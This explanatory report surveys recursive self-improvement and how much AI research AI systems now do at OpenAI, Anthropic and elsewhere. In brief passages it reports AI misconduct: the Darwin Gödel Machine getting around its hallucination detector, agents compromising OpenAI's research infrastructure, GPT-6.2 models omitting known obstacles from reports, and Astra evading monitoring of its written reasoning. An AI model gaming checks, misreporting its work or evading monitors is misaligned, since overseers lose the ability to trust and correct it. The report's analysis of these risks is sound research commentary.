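AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training and works better with better language models, which creates a feedback loop. The loop is extremely weak, however. By the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, 1% more compute lowers the loss by about 0.05%. Nobody has shown that AlphaEvolve's own discoveries made it better at finding algorithms.

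People set the goal, the search space, the evaluator and the budget in all of these projects, which can take longer than expected. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that these experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions.

### A learned learning rule

AlphaEvolve writes programs that a person can read. DiscoRL, which Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, finds a learning rule and stores it in a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the rule determines how an agent changes after it acts and receives a reward. Researchers normally design that rule by hand.

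DiscoRL replaces the hand-written learning rule with a second network, which takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and outputs the targets the agent should move towards. Many agents use this rule to learn to play games. The system then calculates how a slight change in the rule would have affected their rewards, adjusts the rule in the direction that increases them, and repeats. DiscoRL doesn't need a language model, and it gradually adjusts a single rule, whereas AlphaEvolve keeps the best of many candidates.

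A rule learned on 57 Atari video games beat the best human-designed rule it was compared with on those games, and it also worked well on games that were not used in the search. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of a learned rule that transfers to new environments. The transfer is the more important result, because a rule that worked only on Atari games would be of little use elsewhere.

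The learned rule makes agents better at games, but it does not make DiscoRL better at discovering rules, because the outer procedure stayed as its designers wrote it. The designers also chose the goal, decided what information the rule could use, picked the games whose scores served as the evaluator, and supplied the compute.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The next step is to let a system change itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) uses tests instead.

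*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), an article by a Chinese technology blogger, describes a system in which a coding agent edits its own program while the underlying language model stays the same. The system keeps an archive of agents and picks one, which reads its own source code and failure logs and then rewrites its code. The system tests the new version on programming benchmarks. It archives working versions even when they score poorly, because later versions built from a weak agent sometimes perform well.

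The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included better tools for editing files, better handling of long inputs, and a routine that generates several solutions and compares them.

The researchers also ran a version in which the agent that proposed the changes stayed fixed. That version reached only 39.0% on SWE-bench, so about 19 points of the 30-point gain came without improving that agent, and the other 11 came from letting it improve. This is some of the most direct evidence that a system can get better at improving itself. But it is only one comparison, and the design makes such an effect especially likely because editing an agent's code is a programming task.

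The Darwin Gödel Machine still compares well with newer methods. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, a test published in November 2026 applied it and a new method, ELITE, to an agent that scored 60.0% on SWE-bench Pro. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised the score to 86.7%, and ELITE raised it to 85.6%. ELITE took about a ninth of the time, mostly because it combines promising changes without running every candidate on the benchmark.

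The agent chose what to change in its own code but could not change the underlying model. Its designers chose programming as the goal, selected the benchmarks used to evaluate it, and set the budget.

### AIDE²

AIDE², from the start-up Weco AI, applies the idea to research itself. An inner agent edits code for a task, such as training an accurate predictive model, until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's harness, which is the code that handles a language model's prompts, memory and search strategy, but it can't change the model.

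Srikanth and colleagues' system shows the inner agent a public score while it works, then grades its final solution on private data. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its average private grade beats the best so far. Every version has the same budget, so a rewrite can't score higher just by using a larger one.

In July 2026 Weco reported an eight-day run without human intervention. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The baseline, a production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

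The starting agent always refined its highest-scoring solution. The final agent divides its effort between five strategies, such as a conservative one and an aggressive rewrite, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. It also reads a short summary of its past attempts instead of the full record, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and leaves more of the budget for further attempts. No person had to come up with these changes, though many engineers would have had similar ideas.

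The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One was FML-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can improve the code of real machine-learning research projects, on problems such as privacy and continual learning. Another involved a weather-forecasting model, a kind of problem absent from the selection tasks. But progress was uneven, and the agent from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four.

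Comparing eight days with two years is a little unfair to the engineers, because their agent also had to work inside Weco's products. And Weco tested its own system itself. Still, improvement on unfamiliar problems is good evidence that the gains weren't limited to the tasks used for selection.

In the eight-day run, the engineers' agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, was always the outer agent. The new agents never did the rewriting, so the run doesn't fully fit the term "recursive self-improvement". Srikanth and colleagues ran an "ignition test" to see whether a discovered agent would do the outer job better. The agent from step 47 and the engineers' agent each drove three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. Final grades averaged 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The discovered agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps, compared with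 40 for the engineers' agent, but with only three runs each, the researchers considered the result inconclusive.

AIDE² found better research agents, but there is no clear evidence that those agents were better at finding further improved agents. Weco chose the goal, limited the search to the harness, wrote the hidden evaluation and set the budget for every task.

### A model that edits its own weights

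Neither of these systems changed its underlying model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint from November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues had an open model with 27 billion parameters change its own weights, the numbers it had learned in training.

In each session, the model received its own weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a Python workspace. It could write code to change the weights, then compare the edited copy with the original on the same problems. The researchers blocked ordinary training, so every change had to come from the model's own code. In the main experiment, a separate program tested the edit on problems set aside for testing, and the model then decided whether to submit it.

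In eight such sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%, on 490 new problems with eight answers each. Another gained 4.0 points, and the third gained 0.5, which was too little to rule out luck.

Much of the gain comes from the model finishing more of its answers. It often repeated itself until it hit the length limit, once writing the same sentence 549 times. In an earlier session with a shorter limit, about 80% of its answers hit the limit, but 96% of those it finished were correct. The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in a large group of layers, and fewer answers then hit the limit. The repair is useful, but it doesn't suggest that the model learned any new mathematics.

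Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate over the eight sessions, although Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy "only rises". The three edits happened to come in ascending order of accuracy, which would occur by chance one time in six. The experiment did not test whether the second edit could build on the first or whether the edited model was better at editing, and evidence of recursive improvement would require both.

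A second task was to repair a copy of the model in which the researchers had overwritten part of one layer with noise. The copy solved none of the problems before the repair and 33.0% afterward, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The model identified the damaged layer, where the largest value was 1,397 times the typical one, but it also altered 19 other sets of weights that didn't need changing. Applying only its change to the damaged layer would have raised accuracy to 55.0%.

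Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions broke themselves with random changes. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication as of 26 November.

The model chose where to look and what to change, and it helped decide whether to keep the result. The researchers chose the goal and the problems used for scoring, declared some layers off limits, and limited each session to 20 test runs and 200 pieces of code.

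### The evaluator as a bottleneck

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., September 2026), a survey of this field, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a review published two months later, also leaves open whether the gains compound beyond benchmarks such as FML-Bench.

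Wen and colleagues name the quality of feedback as one of the main constraints, which explains much of where these systems succeed. AlphaEvolve tests thousands of candidates. An expert who spent an hour judging each one would need a year of full-time work to get through 2,000. A computer can quickly check a multiplication method or time a piece of code, but nobody has a program that can judge a business strategy or a research direction.

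Finding better ways to train large models is an intermediate case, because the results are easy to score but each test can take a lot of compute. Suppose a reliable test of a new training method took 1% of the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known training run as of mid-2026. Testing 1,000 candidates would then take ten times as much compute as Grok 4. A system can test its ideas on small models instead, but it could then overlook a method whose advantage grows with scale. Human researchers can make the same mistake, though a system could try far more ideas.

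A fast evaluator can also be wrong, and a search that tries thousands of variants is likely to find some that score well because of its mistakes. When researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucinations, it sometimes got around the detection program instead of making the agent's answers more accurate. Its main benchmark, SWE-bench, has a similar weakness. METR's *Notes* summarises a study from March 2026 in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. A rise in the score therefore overstates the rise in useful work.

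Srikanth and colleagues measured how often agents produce false gains, meaning kernels that run faster when tested alone but don't speed up a real training program. They tested 38 combinations of kernel and program. The starting agent produced false gains in 55% of them, the final agent in 32%, and the engineers' agent in 39%. The drop from the starting agent to the final one is encouraging because the loop had never selected agents for avoiding false gains on this task, but false gains were still common.

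False gains can appear without any cheating, because every score contains some luck and the highest of many scores usually contains a lot of it. If 99 rewrites are exactly as good as the original, the best of them will on average still appear better by about two and a half times the typical random error. The system then keeps that version and builds on it. A hidden test doesn't fully solve the problem, because the loop still picks whichever version was luckiest on that test. Results on benchmarks outside the loop are therefore much more convincing than AIDE²'s rise from 0.703 to 0.778.

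However, careful checking is expensive. Huxiu cites a study called *RSI Tax*, in which verification accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement. Most of that cost would remain even if a system could propose changes for free.

The loop occasionally repairs its own evaluator. In the AIDE² experiment, one scoring program crashed whenever a test case failed, and the final agent included a small patch that fixed it. An agent with the same freedom could have made the test easier, so designers have good reason to keep the evaluator out of the search space.

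### Whether discoveries have accelerated

If these systems were transforming research, new results should be arriving faster. In METR's note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked public records up to August 2026 to see whether the overall rate of discovery had changed. They did not consider individual announcements.

In computer security it clearly had. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities that four software producers disclosed.

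| | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August |

At cURL and OpenSSL, most of the extra reports credited AI. At Firefox and Microsoft only a small share did, so some of the rise may have other causes, such as more people looking. The new finds were also less serious on average. Across all software, the security company Vulncheck counted 45% more new vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. Additions to its list of exploited vulnerabilities rose only 10%, but exploitation can lag discovery by months.

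Progress in mathematics has probably sped up as well, but it is harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on a major preprint server doubled between January and July 2026, but this measures writing more than discovery. AI helped settle three questions from well-known lists of open problems that year, including the Jacobian conjecture, which a counterexample disproved. Paul Erdős's many problems also seem to have been solved at a faster rate, although the dates of the solutions are unreliable.

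METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including the chess program Stockfish, the compression of a fixed piece of Wikipedia, and a commercial program for solving optimization problems. The two most relevant are public races to train a small model as fast as possible. In the NanoGPT race, the time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, and five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that. In the other race, to train an image classifier, an AI system set the latest accepted record by cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not an unusually large improvement for this race. A later claim of 1.83 seconds is still unconfirmed, partly because the program may have exploited the rules.

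This suggests that a search needs more than automatic scoring. Both races have automatic scoring, yet AI has contributed much less to them than to finding security flaws. Perhaps people have spent far more on AI for security, or perhaps the races are so competitive that the easy improvements have already been made. METR calls AI's small contribution somewhat of a puzzle, because a study published in January 2026 improved on the best known result in all five optimization problems it tried, at very little cost.

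Public records may also miss the most important work. AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods secret, and a saving of a few percent inside Google would not appear in the NanoGPT race. Outsiders may also lack the best tools, since Anthropic limits how much its Fable 5 model will help with building frontier language models.

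## How much AI research AI now does, and who directs it

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does, so some of this hidden work is now partly visible. Unlike the searches of AlphaEvolve and AIDE², this research has no single score. People and AI systems share the work behind the many decisions about data, code and training that go into a new model. The figures come from the companies themselves, which sell the AI being measured.

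In September 2026, in the first of the two parts of *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that people can direct to do a clearly specified piece of research, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and allows people to help along the way. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

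The September report uses a classification from Epoch AI to divide AI research into six stages: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building the code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. AI's share of the work varies greatly between stages.

### How much work researchers hand over

OpenAI's figures cover coding agents such as its own Codex. The table shows daily use of these agents per researcher, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The August figures come from the September report, and the later ones from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

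| 2026 | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its list prices, but its use of agents has still grown sharply. According to Infobae (2026), agents ran for a typical total of about 46 hours per researcher per day in October, or 5.7 workdays of eight continuous hours each. That was 11 times as much as in May.

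The figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out when the figure was still 3.1 workdays. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total, so the figure doesn't make each researcher equal to six or seven people. Use was also uneven. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a few people were comfortable running many agents while most used them more hesitantly. By mid-October, over two thirds of researchers ran at least four at once at their busiest.

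Researchers value the help. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the first answer means that a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, but the question was hypothetical.

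### What agents finish on their own

OpenAI's second report, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often agents complete a research task without help. It groups tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A 46% success rate can save a researcher time even though more than half of the attempts fail. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and the researcher has to redo every failed attempt from scratch. Delegating then takes an average of 3.3 hours of the researcher's time per task at a 23% success rate and 2.6 hours at 46%. With these invented numbers, delegating would have been slower than working alone in March but modestly faster in October. The saving would be larger if checking were quicker or if failed attempts contained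 something useful.

The rates depend heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's November report with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
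| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving means running finished models and delivering their answers to users.

Because success rates vary so much by task, the overall rate can rise even if the agents don't get any better. Agents would succeed on 36% of tasks if researchers delegated four inference-code tasks for every monitoring task, and on 52% if they delegated equal numbers of each. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so part of the rise since March may come from that change.

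The bias could also go the other way, with the table understating how much the agents have improved. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length corrects for some of this, but the three-hour tasks that researchers trusted to agents in October may have been harder than those they trusted to them in March.

In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Agents may do worst on those tasks, since a vague request or a hard-to-check result makes success difficult to achieve and to confirm. So the doubling since March is good evidence of rapid progress on bounded tasks with clear results, but weaker evidence about research as a whole.

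OpenAI's September claim about a research intern also looks less dramatic given these rates. A month later, agents working alone still failed at nearly two thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The claim is consistent with that failure rate only because the intern works "under human direction". In roughly the six months before September, people stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks of that length.

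### Priorities and ideas

People still choose the goals. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced between January and August 2026, although every category of research work grew. Text volume is a crude measure of influence, since a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence while the code for an experiment runs to thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

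The November report examines where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, pre-training researchers credited every central idea to people. AI models helped implement the ideas.

Some pre-training researchers said they worked out ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, Infobae reports. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

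This is thin evidence for a trend. It comes from a few researchers' recollections of two models, and credit is hard to assign when one side asks the questions and the other suggests many answers. Researchers may take credit for a suggestion because they had to recognise it as good, or give too much credit to a tool they like. Still, in the second pre-training example, the AI did more than save typing. If the researcher's memory is right, the idea would have looked like a failure without the suggested change, and the team might have dropped it.

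### Code

AI has taken over coding more than any other part of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared software) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

This figure and OpenAI's 25% for inference code measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. An engineer may ask Claude for a change, reject the first attempt, explain the problem, and accept the third. Claude has then written all of the merged code without completing the task alone. Each line also counts equally toward the share, whether it belongs to a routine test or a delicate change to the training procedure. A high share means that people have mostly stopped typing code, but they may still be making the decisions.

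AI now does some code checking as well. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said on a podcast that OpenAI runs an automatic AI security scan on every proposed change to its code and blocks any change the scan flags. 龙's *Codex主管Tibo* also reports his claim that AI reviewers are now better than people at finding errors and security problems, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. He thinks people should focus on what a change is meant to do and whether it is worth making.

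AI can speed up work a lot when a researcher only wants to try something out. TechRadar reports that testing an experimental tool at OpenAI used to take several days and now takes one. Progress is slower on software that other teams must rely on, and agents completed only 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure.

### Experiments and monitoring

In an interview before the September announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described AI doing over a weekend the kind of experiment that would once have taken him a week of coding. Until about a year earlier, he had typed all his code by hand, without even autocomplete. He still would not let AI "take the reins and design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

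In August 2026, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Agents probably contributed, but OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over that period, and a researcher with more chips can run more experiments without help from AI. More experiments also don't necessarily lead to more discoveries, because the additional ones may test weaker ideas.

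Agents have also taken over much of the troubleshooting. Several teams held regular sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where researchers took their questions instead. This is some of the more convincing evidence in the September report because it concerns what researchers did when they needed help and doesn't rely on an AI classifier's judgment.

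Agents are much better at monitoring a training run than at launching one, probably because monitoring mostly means reading logs and recognising known signs of trouble, while a single wrong setting can make a launch fail. Even with a 79% success rate, agents fail about one monitoring task in five, so a company would be unwise to leave an expensive run without a person on call.

People also decide when to stop. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted Astra further because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The following week, in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing capacity given to Astra-class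 models fell by another 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the capacity they lost.

### Judging the results

Agents succeeded on 58% of analytical tasks between August and October 2026. OpenAI's researchers still complained that agents lacked "research taste", a sense of which questions and results matter, and that some of their output was "AI slop" that needed careful review before anyone tried it at larger scale. Assignments that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of work to fix.

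Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested judgement more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. Without seeing the papers, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to design and run experiments to answer each question, then interpret the results. The papers' authors graded the work.

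The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the agents made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that had plainly failed. They had trouble choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question. AIDE²'s agents, by contrast, had a score that showed when an approach was going badly.

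Two questions are a very small sample. The judges had also already answered the questions themselves, and may have been hard to satisfy with a different answer. NeurIPS rejects most of the papers it receives, so rejection alone doesn't show that an agent is worse than the average researcher. The judges' reasons are more informative than their verdicts, because a researcher who can't recognise a dead end will waste time on any question.

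Human judgement also depends on honest reports, because most researchers can't inspect every line their agents wrote overnight and read a summary instead. If the summary is selective, a person can still make the final decision, but will base it on a selective account. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra is good at producing what an AI grader will like and bad at working out what the user wanted. His is one user's view combined with feedback he collected, but either fault would be harmful in research.

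### Claude's 26%

Anthropic tries to measure who leads the work, which is more informative than counting code. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to Infobae, leading a task means being able to complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. People were involved in every task measured.

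"Leads" therefore overstates Claude's role. The person who leads a project usually chooses its aim and answers for the result, and here people still did both. Claude is more like a contractor who gets a brief and works out the details.

The 26% also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic's figure is a share of its research work, while OpenAI's is the share of tasks agents completed among those of a certain length delegated to them. If researchers delegated a tenth of their work and agents finished half of that tenth, OpenAI's measure would be 50%, but the agents would have completed only 5% of the total work.

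Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model might overrate work in its own style, or misjudge how much a person had contributed in a conversation it had no access to. A constant bias would affect the level more than the trend, and small errors can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. But the rating models could have changed over that period, as well as the work. The obvious remedy is to give outside reviewers access. METR's review of Anthropic found that AI assists researchers more than it contributes autonomously, which fits the narrow reading of "leads".

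### What OpenAI's "High" threshold means

OpenAI has a formal threshold for this kind of help in its Preparedness Framework, which defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. The framework tracks self-improvement along with other categories, including cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. When the second version appeared in April 2025, Buntz (2025) reported in *OpenAI framework* that the concern about self-improvement is a "major acceleration in the rate of AI R&D".

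In that version, a model reaches "High" for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The model doesn't need to have original ideas or run a project. The level above, "Critical", is for recursive self-improvement, meaning fully automated AI research.

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold; GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes the five tests from the system card, OpenAI's document describing a new model's risks and safeguards.

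| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, from their code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a kernel for an OpenAI chip that runs faster than a reference version and gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already trained model on a given task, within limits on time and compute |
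| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a machine-learning model from competition data, which OpenAI then ranks against reference solutions |

OpenAI treats the first two as an initial stage and the other three as a second, more demanding one. Mowshowitz calls Astra's NanoGPT result a huge jump and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from being little help on a task to being very helpful. He doubts that the tests are enough on their own but thinks they are adequate when combined with experience using the model inside the company.

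OpenAI also has some evidence of that experience from an internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model over working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. This is very close to the comparison in the definition of High. However, the poll was small, the respondents already used the model every day, and the latest internal model may not have been the version OpenAI released.

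All five tests come with a goal and a way of scoring the answer. They show that Astra is a strong engineer, which is what the threshold requires, but they give little evidence of whether it could choose the next experiment. OpenAI's High label for self-improvement is therefore easy to misread, because a model can receive it while people direct all the research.

The safeguards reflect a different worry, that a model helping with research could alter test results, generate bad training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such changes might look like ordinary work and, if nobody caught them, could weaken the safety measures on later models. OpenAI increased its monitoring of Astra for this reason, but it also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring that reads the model's written reasoning.

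### Whether judgement will stay human

OpenAI's researchers mostly think they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at assessing code, data and scientific writing. Sottiaux argues that a clear sense of the goal, good taste in design and a grasp of the whole system will remain hard to replace. He says these skills become more valuable as code becomes easier to produce, because a team can now quickly rebuild a system that would once have taken years, and a badly chosen design spreads just as fast.

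There is a sound economic argument for this. When one part of a job takes less work, the remaining parts take up more of the time. A researcher who used to run one experiment and now runs sixteen has sixteen results to interpret. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks in its own research. Judgement therefore matters more while humans still supply it, but that is no reason to think AI couldn't learn it.

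One of OpenAI's pre-training researchers felt they were better than the models at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last long. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, went further, predicting in November 2026 that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of months away.

Patel's forecast requires a much bigger change than the published figures show. The systems in the forecast would have to choose hypotheses and abandon failing approaches, which is where Kirgis and colleagues' agents did worst. Codex had only just begun to contribute ideas to pre-training. Newer models may do better than those Kirgis and colleagues tested in July, but the tests behind Astra's High rating don't measure these two abilities.

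The claim that people will keep their advantage in judgement also has weak support. That AI is worse than people at something today is weak evidence that it will still be worse next year, as Pachocki's own change of habits shows. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. A company that runs thousands of experiments also has a record of which ideas worked, and a model could in principle learn from that record to predict the results of later experiments. It is uncertain whether such predictions would extend to really new ideas.

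A separate question is whether people will choose to keep control once AI can do the research without them. Pachocki imagines "a whole research lab in a data center" but still wants people in charge and setting the goals. In November, OpenAI cautioned that publishing these measurements did not mean it intended to pursue full recursive self-improvement. People could keep this authority even after AI surpasses them in skill, just as a board of directors can set the aims of a company whose engineering it doesn't understand. But if competitors let their AI make decisions more quickly, a lab that kept people in charge would be at a disadvantage.

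### Salvaggio's objection to the "self"

Eryk Salvaggio, writing for Tech Policy Press in November 2026, thinks the term "recursive self-improvement" credits the machine with too much. He asks what the "self" is, and quotes a technical paper's remark that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". Somebody has to provide the signal that measures whether a system has improved, and change it when it stops working.

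The signal in AlphaEvolve is a scoring program that people wrote, while at OpenAI it is a mixture of tests, measurements and researchers' opinions. When people choose the tests, discard bad results and decide what goes into the next model, a company of people and software is improving, and calling this self-improvement leaves the people out. Salvaggio's point is therefore a fair description of the research behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

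He also argues that recent gains came largely from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Writing code is one such problem, so better code doesn't show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to direct their own improvement. The gap between Astra's test results and its users' complaints supports his argument, as do the difficulties the agents had in the NeurIPS experiment.

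His comparison with audio feedback is less persuasive, because experiments can give AI research new information from outside the model. Salvaggio expects an AI system that learns only from itself to deteriorate, much as sound builds into a howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. When an agent tests a new optimizer by training a small model, though, the loss on unseen text may be worse even if the agent thought the idea was promising. The danger is greater for research that has no such test, where one copy of a model might write an argument and another copy approve it.

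A more practical problem is that agents running on the same model tend to share its habits and blind spots, so sixteen of them are unlikely to bring as wide a range of ideas as sixteen colleagues would. Different instructions or a mix of models can help. AIDE²'s final agent deliberately divided its effort between five strategies, but it relied on a test written by people to determine which of them had worked.

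## Whether AI has sped up AI progress so far

OpenAI's agents now run for dozens of hours a day per researcher, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but neither fact shows that models are improving faster than before. People often confuse how fast a worker finishes a task with how much useful research a company produces or how fast its models improve. Workers can finish tasks far faster while the rate of model improvement barely changes.

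### From faster work to faster progress

If a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and AI makes coding ten times as fast, the same coding takes 4% of a week. Everything else still takes 60%, so the researcher finishes a week's work in 64% of a week and can do about 1.6 times as much work per week.

Research also needs chips for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that quadrupling either one doubles the output, then 1.6 times the labour on the same chips produces about 1.25 times as much research.

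Better methods are also only one reason models improve. On the cautious figures used earlier, growth in physical compute adds 0.70 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, and algorithmic efficiency adds 0.48. If research moves 1.25 times as fast, the 0.48 becomes 0.60 and the total rises from 1.18 to 1.30, so the tenfold gain in coding speed would have made models improve about 10% faster.

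The shares of time and the equal weights are invented, and a company whose researchers mostly write code would gain more. But for effective compute to grow twice as fast while physical compute grew at the same rate, better algorithms would have to add 1.66 orders of magnitude a year, about 3.5 times the old rate of 0.48.

### A trial with and without AI

METR has made the most careful measurements of how AI affects people's speed on a task. In early 2025, Joel Becker and his METR colleagues ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on mature open-source projects they had known for five years on average. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the team's summary of the trial.

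Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains the procedure. Each developer picked real tasks from their own to-do list, split them into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take. The researchers then chose at random whether to allow AI on each task. The developers recorded their screens, reported their times and, after the tasks with AI, estimated how much time it had saved. Because the developers made their first estimates before knowing which tasks would allow AI, the researchers could compare actual with expected times in both groups and adjust for one group having harder tasks.

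| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, which are far better, or about programmers working on unfamiliar code. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant. They thought AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, but AI had raised it to 119%, so they overestimated its effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

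METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. The results pointed to a speed-up this time, but METR (2026) judged them unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the estimate was probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. It also could not trust the times recorded for some participants, because it is hard to tell how long one task took when someone runs several agents at once.

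The first of these problems will get worse as the tools improve, because a trial needs people who are willing to work without them. Amy Deng tried another approach for METR, analysing 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its technical staff, but this can only give an upper bound on the gain.

### Staff who feel 12 times as productive

In October 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR, which collected it, treated it as very loose evidence.

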